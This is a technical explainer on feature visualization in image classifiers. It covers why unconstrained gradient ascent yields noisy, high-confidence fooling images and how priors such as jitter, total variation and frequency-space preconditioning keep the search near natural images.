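# Off-manifold inputs and natural-image priors in feature visualization

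## Optimizing an input, and what it means to stay near real data

Feature visualization, also called activation maximization, is a way to find out what a trained neural network responds to. A researcher picks one part of the network and has a computer search for the input that activates it most strongly. The network is usually an image classifier, a program that takes in a photograph and returns a label such as "candle" or "school bus", and the search produces a synthetic picture. In a neuroscience precedent from the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) begin their survey of the method, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, with that experiment, and credit Erhan, Bengio and others with the 2009 version for artificial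 networks. An experimenter with a cat has to guess which pictures to try, but a researcher with an artificial network can use calculus to work out how to change the picture to increase the response.

Without constraints, the search tends to end in high-frequency noise that no camera would record. Much of the field's effort has gone into constraints that keep the search near natural images. These constraints raise the question, which also applies outside visualization, of how much staying near real data protects against extreme and meaningless high scores.

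### Differentiating with respect to the image

A neural network is a long formula that combines its input numbers with a second set of numbers, called weights. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the input is 150,528 numbers, three brightness values per pixel. Training uses derivatives to adjust the weights. For each weight, the computer calculates how much the network's error would change if that weight increased slightly and everything else stayed the same. It then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error.

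Nothing in this calculation is special to weights. The output depends on the pixels as well, so the same backward pass through the formula also gives, for each of the 150,528 pixel values, the amount by which the output would rise if that value went up slightly. This list of slopes is the input gradient. Feature visualization freezes the weights and moves the image. If x is the image and a(x) is the response of the chosen part of the network, one step of gradient ascent is

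new x = x + ε · ∂a(x)/∂x

where ε is a small step size that the researcher picks by trial. Suppose that raising the red value of one pixel would lift the response at a rate of 4, and raising its neighbour's would lower it at a rate of 1. With ε at 0.01, the step adds 0.04 to the first value and takes 0.01 from the second, and it treats the other 150,526 in the same way. The computer then runs the altered image through the network, works out fresh slopes and steps again. The starting image is often random noise. Like any hill-climbing, the procedure finds a peak near where it began, which need not be the highest one.

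The thing being maximized is called a unit. *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 article in the online journal Distill that set out much of the method's vocabulary, lists the main choices: a single neuron at one position in the image, a channel (the same neuron repeated at every position), a whole layer, or one of the classifier's outputs. A unit can also be a weighted combination of neurons, which amounts to a direction in the space of activations. For a class output, one can maximize either the logit, which is the raw score the network computes for that class, or the probability, which a function called softmax computes from all the logits so that the probabilities add up to one. The article reports that maximizing the logit gave better-looking pictures. The standard explanation is that the probability of "candle" can rise merely because the evidence for every other class has fallen, although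 the article also notes that softmax may just be harder to optimize through. Unlike a probability, a logit has no built-in ceiling, so a search can go on raising it long after the classifier is certain.

### Where the photographs lie

Every possible image of a given size is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and nearly all of those points look like static. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a model to assign a probability to each image in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used it to estimate that, of the 10^9,860 possible greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, about 10^5,180 are natural. An image picked at random would have a one in 10^4,680 chance of being natural.

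The usual geometric description of this thin region is a manifold, which is a set that looks like flat space of some lower dimension k from close up, as the Earth's surface looks flat to a person standing on it. The natural-image manifold is the region where real photographs lie. At any photograph, the directions in which the picture can change slightly and remain a photograph (the light dims, a head turns) form a flat k-dimensional space called the tangent space. An off-manifold input is any input outside the manifold. Static is an extreme case, but a photograph altered too slightly for anyone to notice can also be off the manifold.

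Estimates of k vary widely. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours, and got 26 to 43 for ImageNet. When they tested the method on artificial images with at most ten free factors of variation, the estimates were close to ten. Later work suggests that the method underestimates k when k is large. For MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, Pope and colleagues had found 7 to 13. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, found about 130 using a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, though on more complex images their estimates changed with the type of network inside the model. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) also describes the older estimates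 as severe underestimates. When *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ran eight methods on images of the digit 1 alone, the results ranged from 8 to 85. *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (March 2026) called direct estimation for natural images difficult and used generated images of known dimension instead. All these estimates are far below the pixel count, but they disagree too much for any one of them to carry much weight.

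A prior is any constraint, penalty or learned model that makes the search favour inputs resembling real data. A simple prior is a penalty R(x), such as one on sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, so that the search maximizes a(x) − R(x) instead of a(x). A more complex prior is a generator, a network G that turns a short list of numbers z, the latent code, into an image G(z) resembling its training data. In *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017) define a generative model as that function together with a probability distribution over codes. One of their models generated face images of 12,288 pixel values from codes of 100 numbers.

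### Three meanings of "confined"

The same set-up appears wherever people train one model to score well under another. The policy is the model that produces outputs and is selected or trained for the scores they receive from the scoring model. In feature visualization, the scoring model is the classifier. For a chatbot, the policy is a language model and the scoring model is typically a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. The central question is whether confining a policy's outputs to what a generative model has learned keeps the policy from the extremes that a raw search over inputs reaches. The answer depends on which of three quite different arrangements "confining" refers to.

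A range constraint allows only outputs that a fixed generator can produce. The search looks for the code z that maximizes a(G(z)), instead of changing pixels directly. The constraint still allows improbable outputs. If a code consists of 100 numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, its length will almost always be close to 10, but unless someone adds a limit, a search may try a code of length 50, which the generator would practically never receive in normal use. A range constraint also excludes some real images. Bora and colleagues' error bound for reconstructing pictures from a few measurements includes the distance from the true picture to the nearest one the generator can make. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also notes that a method restricted to the range cannot exactly recover a signal that lies outside it.

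Density weighting charges for improbability. A taxi passenger can go anywhere, but the fare grows with the distance, so a remote restaurant has to be good enough to justify the ride. Bora and colleagues added a charge of this kind on top of their range constraint, a penalty proportional to the squared length of the code, which under a bell-curve distribution measures how improbable the code is. For language models the standard charge is the KL penalty, where KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what the best policy under this penalty looks like. If p(x) is the probability the original model gave to output x, r(x) is the score and β is the price of departing from the original, then

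new probability of x = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates for agents that act over many steps, rewrites the whole objective as a constant minus β times the divergence between the policy and this target. Since a divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two arguments match, the target is the optimum. The formula makes the price concrete. With β equal to 1, an output a million times less probable than another needs a score 13.8 points higher to appear equally often; with β at 0.1, a lead of 1.4 points is enough. So density weighting discourages strange outputs without forbidding them, and a scoring model that errs by a wide enough margin can pay the fare.

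Weighting images by density introduces its own bias. Guth and colleagues found that the probabilities of individual test photographs differed by factors of up to 10^14,000. Small objects on blank backgrounds were the most probable, and dense textures were the least. Textured images still appear in the collection because there are so many more of them. A search that maximizes the score plus log-probability will therefore favor plain pictures, which are individually probable but not typical.

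Under a starting-point constraint, the policy begins as a generative model and training then changes its weights. Korbak and colleagues point out that when training maximizes the score alone, the ideal end state is a policy that produces only the single highest-scoring output. That end state is the same wherever training began. The starting point still matters in practice because training changes the policy gradually and may stop early, but the objective does not keep the policy close to the original model. The common recipe for training chatbots on human preferences starts from a pretrained model and also adds a KL penalty, so a claim that such a policy "stays close to its training data" may rest on either feature.

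### A step inside a flat subspace

A simple calculation shows why confinement could matter so much. Consider a scoring model that multiplies each of the 150,528 pixel values by its own weight and adds up the results. The list of weights, w, is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. Suppose also that real images fill a flat subspace of 100 dimensions, a round number used here because nobody has established the true figure.

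An unrestricted step of length 1 does best when it points along w, and it then raises the score by the length of w, which is close to √150,528, or 388. A step that has to stay inside the subspace can use only the part of w that lies there, its shadow on the subspace. Rotating the axes so that the first 100 of them span the subspace does not change the statistics of a random vector, so the shadow consists of 100 bell-curve numbers and has a length near √100, or 10. The ratio is

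√100 / √150,528 = √(100/150,528) ≈ 0.026

and the confined step gains about 2.6% of what the free one does. The ratio depends on the guess for the dimension, but only through a square root: 26 dimensions would give 1.3%, and 1,000 would give 8%.

The free step is also nearly invisible. Spread over all the pixel values, a length of 1 changes each by about 0.0026 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than one brightness level in an ordinary image file. Under these random weights, a uniform mid-grey picture would have a score with a magnitude of around 194. The free step moves the score by twice that amount, while a confined step of the same length moves it by 10.

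The confined search still gains 10 per unit of distance, and a search takes many steps. If pixel values could grow without limit, it could reach any score the free search reaches by travelling 39 times as far. But pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which limits both searches. Starting from mid-grey, the free search can gain about 60,000 by pushing every pixel value to whichever extreme raises the score. The confined search can travel at most 194 units, so it gains at most about 1,940. In this toy example, confinement reduces the maximum gain by about as much as it reduces the gain per unit of distance, but the search can still exploit the score to some extent.

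Real classifiers do not have random weights, but training can leave part of their weights at random starting values. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied small networks whose training data lie in a flat subspace and in which only the first layer learns. Each training example changes a first-layer weight vector by some multiple of the example itself, so if all the examples lie in the subspace, the part of the weights that points out of it never changes. They proved that, as a result, a large gradient out of the subspace survives training. Smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, reduced this gradient. The toy's random weights are therefore a fair description of this simple case for directions out of the subspace.

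Training increases the fraction of a classifier's input gradient that lies in the tangent space. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues measured this fraction in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022), using generated digits on a known 10-dimensional manifold in a 1,024-dimensional space. The rule from the toy example gives √(10/1,024), or about 0.10, for a random vector. An ordinary trained network averaged 0.31. Adversarial training, which trains the network on images deliberately altered to fool it, raised the average to 0.68. For a small step, this fraction equals the gain from a search confined to the manifold divided by the gain from a free search. In this experiment, a confined search was therefore about a third as fast as a free one, and about two thirds as fast after adversarial training. Enlarging the same digits to 256 by 256 pixels lowered the fraction again,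 which suggests that large photographs resemble the toy example more than small digits do.

The other simplification is treating the manifold as a flat subspace. A real manifold curves, so a long straight step along the tangent space leaves it, and a search confined to the manifold has to keep turning as the allowed directions change. There may also be more than one manifold. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) found different dimensions for different classes of image and argued for a collection of separate pieces. In Guth and colleagues' model, the number of directions open to small changes varies enormously from picture to picture, and around densely textured images it comes close to the number of pixels. Near such an image, requiring the picture to stay natural would reduce the gain from a small step very little.

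## Gradient ascent on raw pixels: why the result is noise

The first activation maximization on artificial networks produced recognizable patterns rather than noise. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) used two kinds of network that had learned, without labels, to model small images of handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels) and patches of natural scenes (12 by 12). The search began from random pixels and followed the gradient of one unit. Its only constraint was on the image's length, the square root of the sum of squared pixel values, which it rescaled after every step to match the training average. Pixel values could leave the range from 0 to 1, because enforcing that range on the digits made the results worse. Units in the second and third layers yielded gratings, corners and shapes resembling digits, and most of the nine random starts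 led to roughly the same pattern. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the search stopped converging on a single maximum, which Erhan and colleagues attributed to the greater complexity of the data.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the method to a classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Starting from a blank image, they maximized the logit of a class minus a penalty on the squared length of the image. The results showed dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, often several times in one image. The penalty was already a weak prior. They did not report the classifier's confidence on these images.

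In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) repeated the experiment on AlexNet, then the best-known image classifier, but maximized the class probability. They started from the average ImageNet picture plus faint noise. Without a penalty, the network's confidence quickly passed 99.99% on images that people could not recognize. With a penalty on pixel size, the images became more recognizable and the average confidence fell to 98.6%. Under a stronger blur, many classes never reached 99%. The network was less confident about real photographs, with a median confidence of 60.3% on 50,000 test photographs and 86.7% on those it classified correctly.

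By 2017 the standard network for this work was GoogLeNet, a deeper ImageNet classifier. The Distill article *Feature Visualization* shows that when a search maximizes a GoogLeNet neuron with no constraint, the image fills with high-frequency patterns, in which brightness flips from one pixel to the next. Careful tuning of the step size does not help. A long enough run brings out some of what the neuron detects in real photographs, but the noise still dominates. The article states that its authors "don't fully understand" why the patterns form. The proposed explanations are compatible with one another, and the experiments behind them do not measure how much each contributes to the final image.

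### No training signal away from the photographs

Training measures a classifier's errors only on photographs, so two networks that give the same outputs for every photograph have the same loss, however differently they respond to static. Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis was that a classifier learns boundaries between classes, so the region it assigns to "lion" can be far larger than the region that lion photographs occupy. Gradient ascent can then move deep into the larger region, far from every boundary, without coming near the lion photographs.

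Classifiers are confident about random noise even when it has not been optimized. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%. The figures for a network trained on small colour photographs were 93.4% and 84.4%.

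*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large family of networks becomes almost certain of a class when almost any input is scaled up far enough. These networks are built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays in one region. The logits there grow at constant rates, so the fastest-growing one pulls ahead of the others and the probability of its class approaches 1. The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values have limits, so it does not strictly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues point out.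 It does show that nothing in the design of these networks makes confidence fade with distance from the data.

Radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near particular points, do become almost undecided far from their training data, and one that Goodfellow and colleagues tested made no errors on the noise images. Changing the training also helps, up to a point. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to reject random noise perfectly, but a single gradient step from a noise image could still fool it. Hein and colleagues saw the same weakness when they trained on noise alone, and got much better results by training on the most confidently classified image they could find near each noise image. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class to the network and proves that the network comes to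 predict this class as inputs move away from the data.

These experiments are strong evidence that high scores exist off the manifold because training signal is missing there, but they explain less well why the optimized images look like static. Melamed and colleagues showed that, in small networks, weights keep their random starting values in directions outside the data, which is a plausible source of the static. If much of a large classifier's gradient comes from these leftover random values, the gradient itself looks like static, and gradient ascent adds it to the image. Nobody has proved this for networks of GoogLeNet's size.

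### Checkerboards in the gradient

Some of the texture comes from the architecture. A convolution slides a small grid of weights over the image and takes a weighted sum at each position. Classifiers often use a stride of 2, moving the grid two pixels at a time, to reduce the resolution. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a minimal example with a 16-by-16 image, a 2-by-2 grid with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, and a response equal to the sum of all the outputs. With stride 2, each pixel is multiplied by exactly one of the four weights. The gradient is therefore +1 at three pixels of every 2-by-2 block and −1 at the fourth, which makes a regular pattern at the finest scale the image can hold. With stride 1, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by all four weights, so these pixels would all have the same gradient, 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

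Max pooling, another way of shrinking an image inside a network, keeps only the largest value in each block. During backpropagation, the position that held that value receives the whole gradient, and the other positions in the block receive zero. Average pooling divides the gradient evenly among all positions in the block.

*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect in ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional classifier. High-frequency content in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained copy with random weights showed a similar trend, so training cannot be the cause. Replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced the high frequencies, though some remained. In VGG16, an older network, pooling with a stride of 1 also reduced them, but a stride of 4 produced no more of them than a stride of 2.

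These operations are known to print fine patterns into the gradient, and it is reasonable to infer, though not established, that the same patterns cause the noise in a finished visualization. Muzellec and colleagues studied heat maps that mark the important pixels of a given photograph. A heat map needs only one gradient, whereas a visualization adds up hundreds or thousands, so patterns that shift from step to step could partly cancel. The fine patterns can still matter to a search, even though the same study found that filtering out high frequencies hardly affected how well the gradient predicted changes in the network's output. A search moves along the gradient itself, and in that direction every component of the gradient contributes to the increase in response. The checkerboard comes from slopes that are correctly computed for that network, and following them does raise the response.

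The networks of Erhan and colleagues had no strided convolutions or pooling, which is consistent with the idea that these operations contribute to the noise. But those networks also had far smaller inputs and were trained differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

### Many small changes add up

The number of pixels matters as well. In the earlier example with random weights, a nearly invisible step moved the score a long way. Goodfellow and colleagues give a general rule for such weighted sums. If each of n pixel values moves by ε in whichever direction its weight favours, and the weights have average size m, the response rises by

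ε · m · n

As the number of pixel values n grows, the total change in the unit's activation grows with it, while the largest change to any pixel value stays at ε. With ε = 0.007, too small a change for the eye to notice, and an average weight size of m = 0.01, the activation rises by about 0.05 for a digit image with 784 pixel values and by about 10.5 for a colour photograph with 150,528. Networks with more inputs tend to have smaller weights, so the real difference is smaller, but the larger image still gains more. An image can therefore excite the unit without containing any visible object.

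This is simple arithmetic for a weighted sum, but whether it carries over to deep networks is disputed. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it does, because designers build networks to behave almost linearly so that they train smoothly. In their plots, the logits rose and fell in nearly straight stretches as an image moved along such a direction. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption by finding every point along a line where a network switches from one linear piece to another. Directions that fool a network crossed more pieces than random directions did, whereas a strictly linear account predicts that the original and altered images lie on the same piece. This rules out the strict account, but a looser one remains possible because contributions can accumulate across many pieces as long as the slopes mostly keep their signs.

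### Raising a probability without raising the logit

The choice between logit and probability changes what the search looks for. If S is the list of logits, the probability of class c is exp(S_c) divided by the sum of exp(S_k) over all classes k. The slope of its logarithm is

slope of log p_c = slope of S_c − Σ_k p_k · (slope of S_k)

The first term raises the logit for the target class, while the second lowers the logits for all classes, each weighted by its current probability. Suppose all 1,000 logits of an ImageNet classifier start at zero, giving every class a probability of 0.1%. Raising the logit for "candle" to 16.1 brings its probability to 99.99%. Leaving that logit at zero and lowering the other 999 to −16.1 has the same effect, but the resulting image need not have anything to do with candles. Simonyan and colleagues gave this as their reason for maximizing the logit. They also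 tried maximizing the probability, but the images were less clear.

The rival explanation, that softmax is simply harder to optimize through, has some mathematical support. With the other logits fixed, the probability changes at a rate of p(1 − p) per unit of the target logit. That rate is about 0.001 at the start of this example and 0.0001 at the end, so the search is slow at both extremes. Taking the logarithm removes the problem at the start. But the Distill article "Feature Visualization" reports that an equivalent trick did no better than raw probabilities, which counts against this explanation.

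Maximizing logits also has a drawback. The later survey by Nguyen and colleagues gives the example of the hartebeest, an African antelope. An image that maximizes the hartebeest logit will probably excite the "impala" unit as well, sometimes more strongly. Maximizing the probability instead favors features that distinguish the hartebeest from other classes. A confidence of 99.99% therefore means that one class is far ahead of the rest, but it does not measure how strongly the unit responds.

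### Fooling a classifier without gradients

Most of *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* is about searches that don't compute gradients. Nguyen and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best image found so far for each class. At each step, it picks an image at random, alters it, and stores the result for every class in which the network scores it higher than the current best. They tested it on AlexNet and on LeNet, a small network that misclassifies fewer than 1% of handwritten digits.

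They stored the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel value is a separate number that mutates independently, and the starting image is random noise. In the indirect encoding, a small network evolves instead. It takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. The network uses functions such as sines and bell curves, so its pictures tend to have repetition and symmetry. This encoding can produce recognizable pictures, because visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used it to breed them by choosing the ones they liked.

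| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | Indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Nguyen and colleagues hoped to produce recognizable images but mostly did not. On ImageNet, where the median confidence was low, the direct encoding still found images that scored at least 99% for 45 classes. The median was low because the search was weak, since gradient ascent on the same pixels easily reached 99.99%. Goodfellow and colleagues thought evolution was unnecessary for small images. On a classifier with ten classes, one gradient step from random noise produced a fooling image for the chosen class 75.3% of the time on average.

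The indirect encoding is more relevant to confinement. It excludes static and favours smooth, orderly pictures, yet it fooled AlexNet far more often than the direct encoding did, after a quarter as many generations. The pictures contained fragments of their class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball or a grid of buttons for a remote control, but not the object itself. Removing some of the repeated elements often lowered the score slightly, so repetition accounted for some of the confidence. The result shows that an encoding can exclude noise and still produce meaningless high scores. It does not settle what a learned generator would do, because this encoding had learned nothing from photographs.

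Cats and dogs were the hardest classes to fake. Nguyen and colleagues suggest two explanations. Because the scores are probabilities, an image has to score high for one breed of spaniel and low for the many similar breeds in ImageNet. The network may also have learned cats and dogs better because it had seen so many of them.

Many of the images also fooled networks they had not evolved against. Two copies of AlexNet trained from different random starts gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images, although only 6.1% scored above 99% on both. When the search used the averaged outputs of three different networks, it still reached 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

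Retraining had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues added the fooling images to the training data as a separate class, then evolved new ones. LeNet was still easy to fool after 15 rounds. One round cut AlexNet's median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognizable Picbreeder images into the fooling class, so it had learned to detect the style of the encoding. Retraining AlexNet this way blocks this particular search but doesn't teach the network to distinguish photographs from other images in general.

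### Newer architectures

These classifiers are now old, and many current ones are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and combine information across all of them. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) compares one of them, ViT-B/16, with three convolutional networks. It describes noise as the usual outcome of raw pixel search, but its own visualizations use remedies such as random shifts and rotations, so they do not show what an unconstrained search would find. Even with these remedies, the images for MobileNet, the smallest of the four networks, were full of repeated ladybirds or butterflies, and the transformer's images were diffuse, with no clear outlines. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) also reports that existing methods often still produce unrecognizable pictures full of repeated patterns.

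Zhu and Cangelosi came closest to a raw pixel search when they altered photographs slightly to raise the logit of a wrong class. The changes that worked on the transformer formed a visible grid, which was absent or much fainter for ResNet50V2. Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that the transformer's patches cause the grid. This is plausible because ViT-B/16 applies the same weights to every patch of 16 by 16 pixels, which amounts to a convolution with a stride of 16, so a pattern in the gradient could repeat every 16 pixels. Muzellec and colleagues found that transformer gradients are otherwise smoother than those of convolutional networks, which they attribute to the absence of max pooling.

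## Jitter, rotation and frequency limits: how simple priors remove the noise

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), working at Google, showed in *Inceptionism* that a weak assumption about photographs could produce recognizable pictures instead of noise. They started from random noise and searched for an image that a classifier would label "banana". The search did not work very well until they required the image to have statistics similar to those of photographs, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. The pictures also revealed a flaw in one network. Its images of dumbbells included a muscular arm, perhaps because every dumbbell in its training images had someone holding it.

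Over the next two years, researchers tried many such constraints. Most either suppressed fine detail or required the image to keep exciting the unit after the image was moved slightly. Researchers wrote these priors by hand as rules, whereas the priors in the next section are models trained on images.

### The search loop with random transformations

The same Google post introduced what became known as DeepDream, which starts from a photograph and strengthens whatever a chosen layer already detects in it. A cloud that looks slightly like a bird becomes more birdlike with every step, until a detailed bird appears. Google released the code as a notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*. Before computing each gradient, the program shifts the image by a random number of pixels, up to 32 in each direction, and shifts it back after the update. This random shift is called jitter. The program takes ten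 steps at each of four image sizes, increasing the size by a factor of 1.4 each time, so coarse shapes form before fine ones. A step changes pixel values by an average of 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 255.

In 2017, the Distill article *Feature Visualization* combined jitter with random rotation and scaling, under the name transformation robustness. Lucid, the open-source library that accompanies the article, can run a small version of the search on an image of 64 by 64 pixels. One step goes as follows:

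1. Build the image from the numbers that the search controls. These can be pixel values or, as in this example, the strengths of waves, which a later part of this section explains.
2. Pad the image by two pixels on each side and shift it by up to one pixel. Resize it by a random factor between 0.91 and 1.1, and rotate it by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
3. Run the transformed image through the network and read off the unit's response.
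4. Compute the slopes backward through the network and then through the transformations. If a pixel moved one place to the right in step 2, its slope now moves one place to the left. DeepDream's code shifts the image back explicitly, but here the backward pass undoes the transformation automatically.
5. Update the numbers and return to step 1 with a new random transformation.

The small version runs for 2,048 steps. For most of its pictures, the article used 2,560 steps and larger shifts: a jitter of up to 16 pixels, scaling by up to 5% either way, rotation by up to 5 degrees and a second jitter of up to 8 pixels.

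### Why shifting the image cancels the checkerboard

Strides and pooling create patterns in the gradient that are fixed to the network's pixel grid, so they stay in place when the image moves. In the simplest pattern, a row of the gradient alternates +1, −1, +1, −1. If the program shifts the image by one pixel, computes the gradient and shifts both back, the same row becomes −1, +1, −1, +1, and averaging the two rows gives zero.

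The earlier stride-2 example, with slopes of 1, 1, 1 and −1 in each 2-by-2 block, works the same way. A random shift of zero or one pixel in each direction gives four equally likely alignments, so every pixel receives each of the four slopes a quarter of the time. The average is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5 everywhere. Apart from a constant factor, this is the gradient the network would have with a stride of 1.

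Jitter affects real content differently because a convolutional network responds in much the same way to an eye wherever it appears, so the slopes that would sharpen the eye move with it. Once the program undoes the shift, the slopes land on the same image pixels each time and add up. Over 2,048 steps of one unit each, a consistent slope changes a pixel by 2,048 units, while a slope whose sign flips at random changes it by about √2,048, or 45.

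A one-pixel jitter cancels only the finest pattern. Stripes that repeat every four pixels keep 71% of their strength when averaged over shifts of zero and one. Coarser patterns need larger shifts. Deep networks can produce these patterns because the strides of their layers multiply, reaching 32 pixels in the last layers of AlexNet. DeepDream's jitter covers 65 positions in each direction, which is two full cycles of a 32-pixel pattern plus one position, so averaging over them leaves only 1/65 of that pattern's strength.

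Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, similarly explain that jitter counteracts the downsampling in a network's early layers. They maximized AlexNet's "tree frog" unit with and without jitter, and the structures were larger and crisper with it. This is an advantage over blurring, which removes noise by softening the whole picture.

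Random transformations also change what the search is looking for. It no longer maximizes the response to one exact image x, but the average response over all the transformed versions:

average over transformations τ of a(τ(x))

An image that excites the unit only at one precise alignment now scores badly. Adding rotation to jitter makes the test stricter. Turning an image by 5 degrees moves a pixel 100 pixels from the centre by almost 9 pixels but leaves the centre in place, so no single shift can restore the alignment. Rotating and resizing also average neighbouring pixels, which weakens any pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next. Networks trained on adversarial images need less of this regularization because their raw gradients already look more natural.

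### Penalties on fine detail, and the edges they remove

Total variation is a penalty that adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's version, the cost of an image is, up to a constant,

R(x) = Σ [ (right neighbour − pixel)² + (lower neighbour − pixel)² ]^(β/2)

where the sum runs over all pixels and β is a number the researcher chooses. The standard form has β = 1. In a single row of 224 pixels, values that alternate between 0 and 1 then cost 223, and one sharp edge between a black half and a white half costs 1. The penalty is therefore very effective against noise and cheap for a picture with a few clean outlines.

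When Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed images from a network's activity, β = 1 left isolated bright spikes. At that setting, a rise from 0 to 1 adds the same penalty whether it happens at one pixel or in ten steps of 0.1, so nothing discourages abrupt changes, and the penalty is smallest when they surround a small spot with a short perimeter. Raising β to 2 removes the spikes because the sharp edge still adds 1 while the ten-step ramp adds only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, but favoring gradual changes also blurs the picture. Values of β below 1 fit the statistics of real photographs better but make the spikes worse, so β = 2 gave the cleanest results despite fitting those statistics less well than the lower values.

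Blurring the image after every step, as Nguyen and colleagues did in their AlexNet experiments, has a similar drawback. An image can be described as a sum of waves of brightness, from low-frequency waves that span the picture to high-frequency stripes a single pixel wide. *Feature Visualization* points out that blurring in effect penalizes each wave, and penalizes higher frequencies more. Sharp edges consist partly of high-frequency waves, so blurring weakens them along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which averages each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar brightness, preserves edges better, but the article describes the improvement as slight.

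Another option is to blur the gradient instead of the image. High frequencies then build up slowly, but they can still form if the gradient consistently reinforces them. The article argues that this is a different kind of operation from a penalty.

### Searching over waves instead of pixels

The Distill recipe applies this idea through the way it describes the image. The search controls the strengths of the waves, and an inverse Fourier transform, the standard formula for adding waves together, turns them into pixels:

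x = F⁻¹(w · z)

z is the list of numbers that the search changes, and w is a fixed list of scaling factors, one per wave, each roughly one divided by that wave's frequency. The factors reflect the fact that broad waves are much stronger than fine ones in photographs. With this scaling, the z values for a typical photograph are about the same size for every wave.

The scaling slows the growth of fine waves. Plain gradient ascent multiplies each wave's change by w twice, once in computing the slope with respect to z and again in converting the change in z back into a change in the image. A wave with 100 cycles across the image therefore grows 10,000 times more slowly than a wave with one cycle, if both have the same slope in the original image. The article used Adam, an optimizer that gives every variable a step of similar size regardless of its slope, which removes one factor of w and reduces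 the ratio to about 100.

Colours get similar treatment. The red, green and blue values of a photograph tend to rise and fall together, so the article measures these correlations in the training set and uses them to define three new colour axes that vary independently. Steps along these axes mostly change brightness, and strong tints build up more slowly.

Changing the variables in this way is called preconditioning. It changes which direction is steepest from a given starting point and how fast the search moves in each direction, and therefore which maximum the search approaches. Every image is still available and keeps its score, including the noisy, high-scoring ones, so an image that was a local maximum remains one.

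It is unclear whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also keeps it away from noise, and *Feature Visualization* reports evidence on both sides. Gradient ascent kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests that it had not converged and was still moving slowly. But with every other prior switched off, preconditioning seemed to reduce the high-frequency patterns. Of the three kinds of confinement described earlier, preconditioning most resembles a starting-point constraint, because it affects where a search of limited length ends up without changing the objective. Transformation robustness and total variation do change the objective, so their effect does not depend on stopping early.

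### MACO: fixing the strength of every frequency

The recipe worked on GoogLeNet but not on many later networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, used it to make ten visualizations for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes of a vision transformer. On average, these had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. Visualizations of older networks such as VGG did not have this excess. Fel and colleagues suggest that slowing down high frequencies is not enough in very deep networks, and report that adding more transformations did not help.

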